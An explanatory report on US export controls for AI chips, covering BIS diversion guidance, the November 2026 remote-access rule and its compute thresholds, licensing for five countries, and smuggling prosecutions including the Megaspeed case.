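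The power check is useful because electricity use is hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so an order for 250 servers needs about 2.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the buyer's site has a one-megawatt connection, most of the servers must be going somewhere else. BIS also wants extra scrutiny of sites that can supply 10 megawatts or more, enough for 6,000 to 8,000 H100s, depending on cooling.

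BIS suggests asking distributors whether they will keep the chips in stock or resell them, and to whom. A seller that asks would have a record of the next owner, though BIS would see it only on request.

### Why optional advice creates liability

Many export violations depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. Once BIS has published a list of warning signs, a seller who saw several of them has trouble claiming that the diversion was unexpected. If a seller ships to a distributor that refused to name its parent company and the chips turn up in China, prosecutors can point to the published red flag and to the unanswered question in the seller's own correspondence.

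Companies can't protect themselves by declining to ask either, because BIS warns them not to "self-blind". The law firm Reed Smith advises that violations can bring civil or criminal penalties. Another firm, Hughes Hubbard, saw the May 2025 documents as groundwork for more enforcement based on high probability.

BIS used the same technique in separate guidance on Chinese-made chips, such as certain Huawei Ascend processors. It announced that companies had likely made these chips in violation of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, this announcement passed BIS's knowledge on to the whole industry.

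BIS can also put foreign companies on its Entity List, even if they haven't violated the EAR. Suppliers then need a license to sell to them.

The guidance was weaker on remote access. It warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies could require a license, but only if the supplier knew the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier that knew only that a Chinese internet company would rent the chips would not meet that condition.

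### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The rule of November 19, 2026 removes the need to prove a military purpose. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In H100s, that is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

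This is about 95 servers, or roughly a tenth of what a 10-megawatt site could run. For chips four times as powerful, the threshold would be about 190 chips.

A customer can train a large AI model while staying below that threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. The same training would take 750 chips about five months.

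BIS licenses the movement of chips to the data center, not the cloud service itself, and it treats a later change in whom the chips serve as a transfer. This leaves part of the agency's old position on cloud computing intact, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes. It also extends the control beyond the first sale. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must get a license, even if it took no part in the original export.

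Companies also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. The EAR usually exempts foreign goods with a small share of US content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here.

The rules also cover computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026) gives the example of a customer from outside China that trains an AI model for a Chinese company. Data centers therefore have to check who owns their customers and whom those customers work for.

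The rule adds together "linked data centers" to stop operators from splitting a large contract between buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. The table applies the rule to one Chinese customer renting H100s in a country where the chips themselves need no license, such as Japan.

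| What the customer rents | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---:|---|
| 500 of 10,000 chips at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 900 of 10,000 chips at one site | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two large linked sites | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 700 chips at each of two large unlinked sites with different owners | 11.1 million at each | No |
| 700 of 1,000 chips at one site | 11.1 million | Yes, according to BIS |

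In the fourth case, the customer has 1,400 chips without a license and could rent more from another provider. If it connected the two clusters to train one model, the sites might count as linked, but neither provider would necessarily know.

The last case falls below the new threshold. But BIS maintains that the older headquarters test already applies when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data center and uses more than 50% of its computing power. This would make some past deployments violations, despite the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable, which is reasonable because data centers had little warning that a customer's share of the computing power could determine whether they needed a license. BIS can reply that it has aimed since 2023 to stop Chinese companies from training models in other countries, but a stated aim is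 less clear guidance than a written threshold.

### Recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts based on users' behavior. Anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software is not exempt, even if it also makes recommendations. Companies that use the exemption must report to BIS.

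BIS justifies the exemption by saying that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Compliance is hard to check because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. To tell the difference, a data center would need usage logs or some other view of the customer's work, which many customers would resist providing.

Data centers that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that expect to buy more chips, but an operator with no plans to expand could still face enforcement for violating the rule.

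### Licenses for five countries

The rule's license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within each country. If the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, the supplier can instead report the transaction under § 743.10 of the EAR. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

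According to 日本時事新聞, the report must include:

- the name, address and telephone number of every party to the transaction
- the same details for their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination
- the product's name, control entry and TPP

These details would show BIS that a US cloud company has received chips in Malaysia and who handled the shipment. They don't identify individual chips or show whether the chips stay there.

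BIS expects a net increase of about 970 filings a year, taking 440 hours in total, or about 27 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but not to trace a customer's owners through several countries.

The rule may also have removed a better source of information. 日本時事新聞 lists the validated end-user program for data centers among the provisions that BIS deleted, but it doesn't distinguish the 2024 version from the two programs that replaced it. If all three are gone, operators in the five countries can't apply for advance approval, and no standing program requires foreign data centers to send BIS an inventory twice a year.

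Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choices, and asks whether better enforcement of existing rules would achieve more. Public cases support the choice of Singapore and Malaysia, since several alleged smuggling routes ran through them. There is much less public evidence for choosing Brazil. Licensing can also support enforcement, because an application gives investigators names and addresses before the chips leave.

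Enforcement will depend on BIS, which did not draft the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS officials will have to interpret the rule for companies and decide license applications, and they can still revise it after public comments close in January 2027.

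### How many chips do smugglers move?

Smuggling estimates vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The report relied on indirect evidence, such as press investigations of smuggling networks, because nobody has a list of missing chips.

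The estimate shows that the problem could be large, but it covers a year before BIS issued either the guidance or the new rule, so it can't show whether either worked. A later estimate would also be hard to interpret because, until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad with little legal risk. If the new rule makes renting harder, some may turn to smugglers, and smuggling could rise even as China's total access to chips falls.

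Criminal cases give more detail about how chips are diverted. In August 2025, the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company founded shortly after the October 2022 controls. Prosecutors alleged that it shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia to hide that they were going to China. The records misidentified the buyer. A US official in Singapore couldn't confirm that one large order had arrived, or find the supposed customer at its address. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. A seller following the May 2025 guidance would have had reason to ask about ALX's age and its customer's address.

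Later that year, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They had falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their recipients. Investigators found more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The exporter had written the export filings itself, so they were of little use in this case until someone compared them with bank records.

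Both companies were American, which shows a weakness in the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers. A front company in Texas or California could claim it. The report on ultimate parents would help if the front had a Chinese parent on paper, but not if its owner was a US resident acting for a buyer in China.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people tied to the US server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. According to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors and moved labels from the real machines onto them. If that is true, an inspector who only read the labels would have recorded a complete inventory. To detect the swap, the inspector would have had to switch on the servers and read the serial numbers stored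 in their electronics.

These cases can't show how common smuggling is, because prosecutors bring the cases they can prove. A rise in charges could mean more smuggling, more investigators or better tips.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Officials can be slow to act on a suspicion, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the government's chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company with Singapore police. Singapore has also investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia.

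BIS added Megaspeed and its affiliates to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and cites a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not say that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Missing records explain only part of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had acted late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid damaging relations with China.

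BIS had to name each of the seven companies because a rule that would automatically cover affiliates of listed companies is on hold. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027. Until then, a new affiliate wouldn't automatically face the listed company's restrictions, although shipping AI chips to it in Singapore or Malaysia would still generally require a license.

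Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had briefly resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. His testimony matters because Nvidia has better sales records than any outsider and had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but he did not estimate the scale of the smuggling. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).
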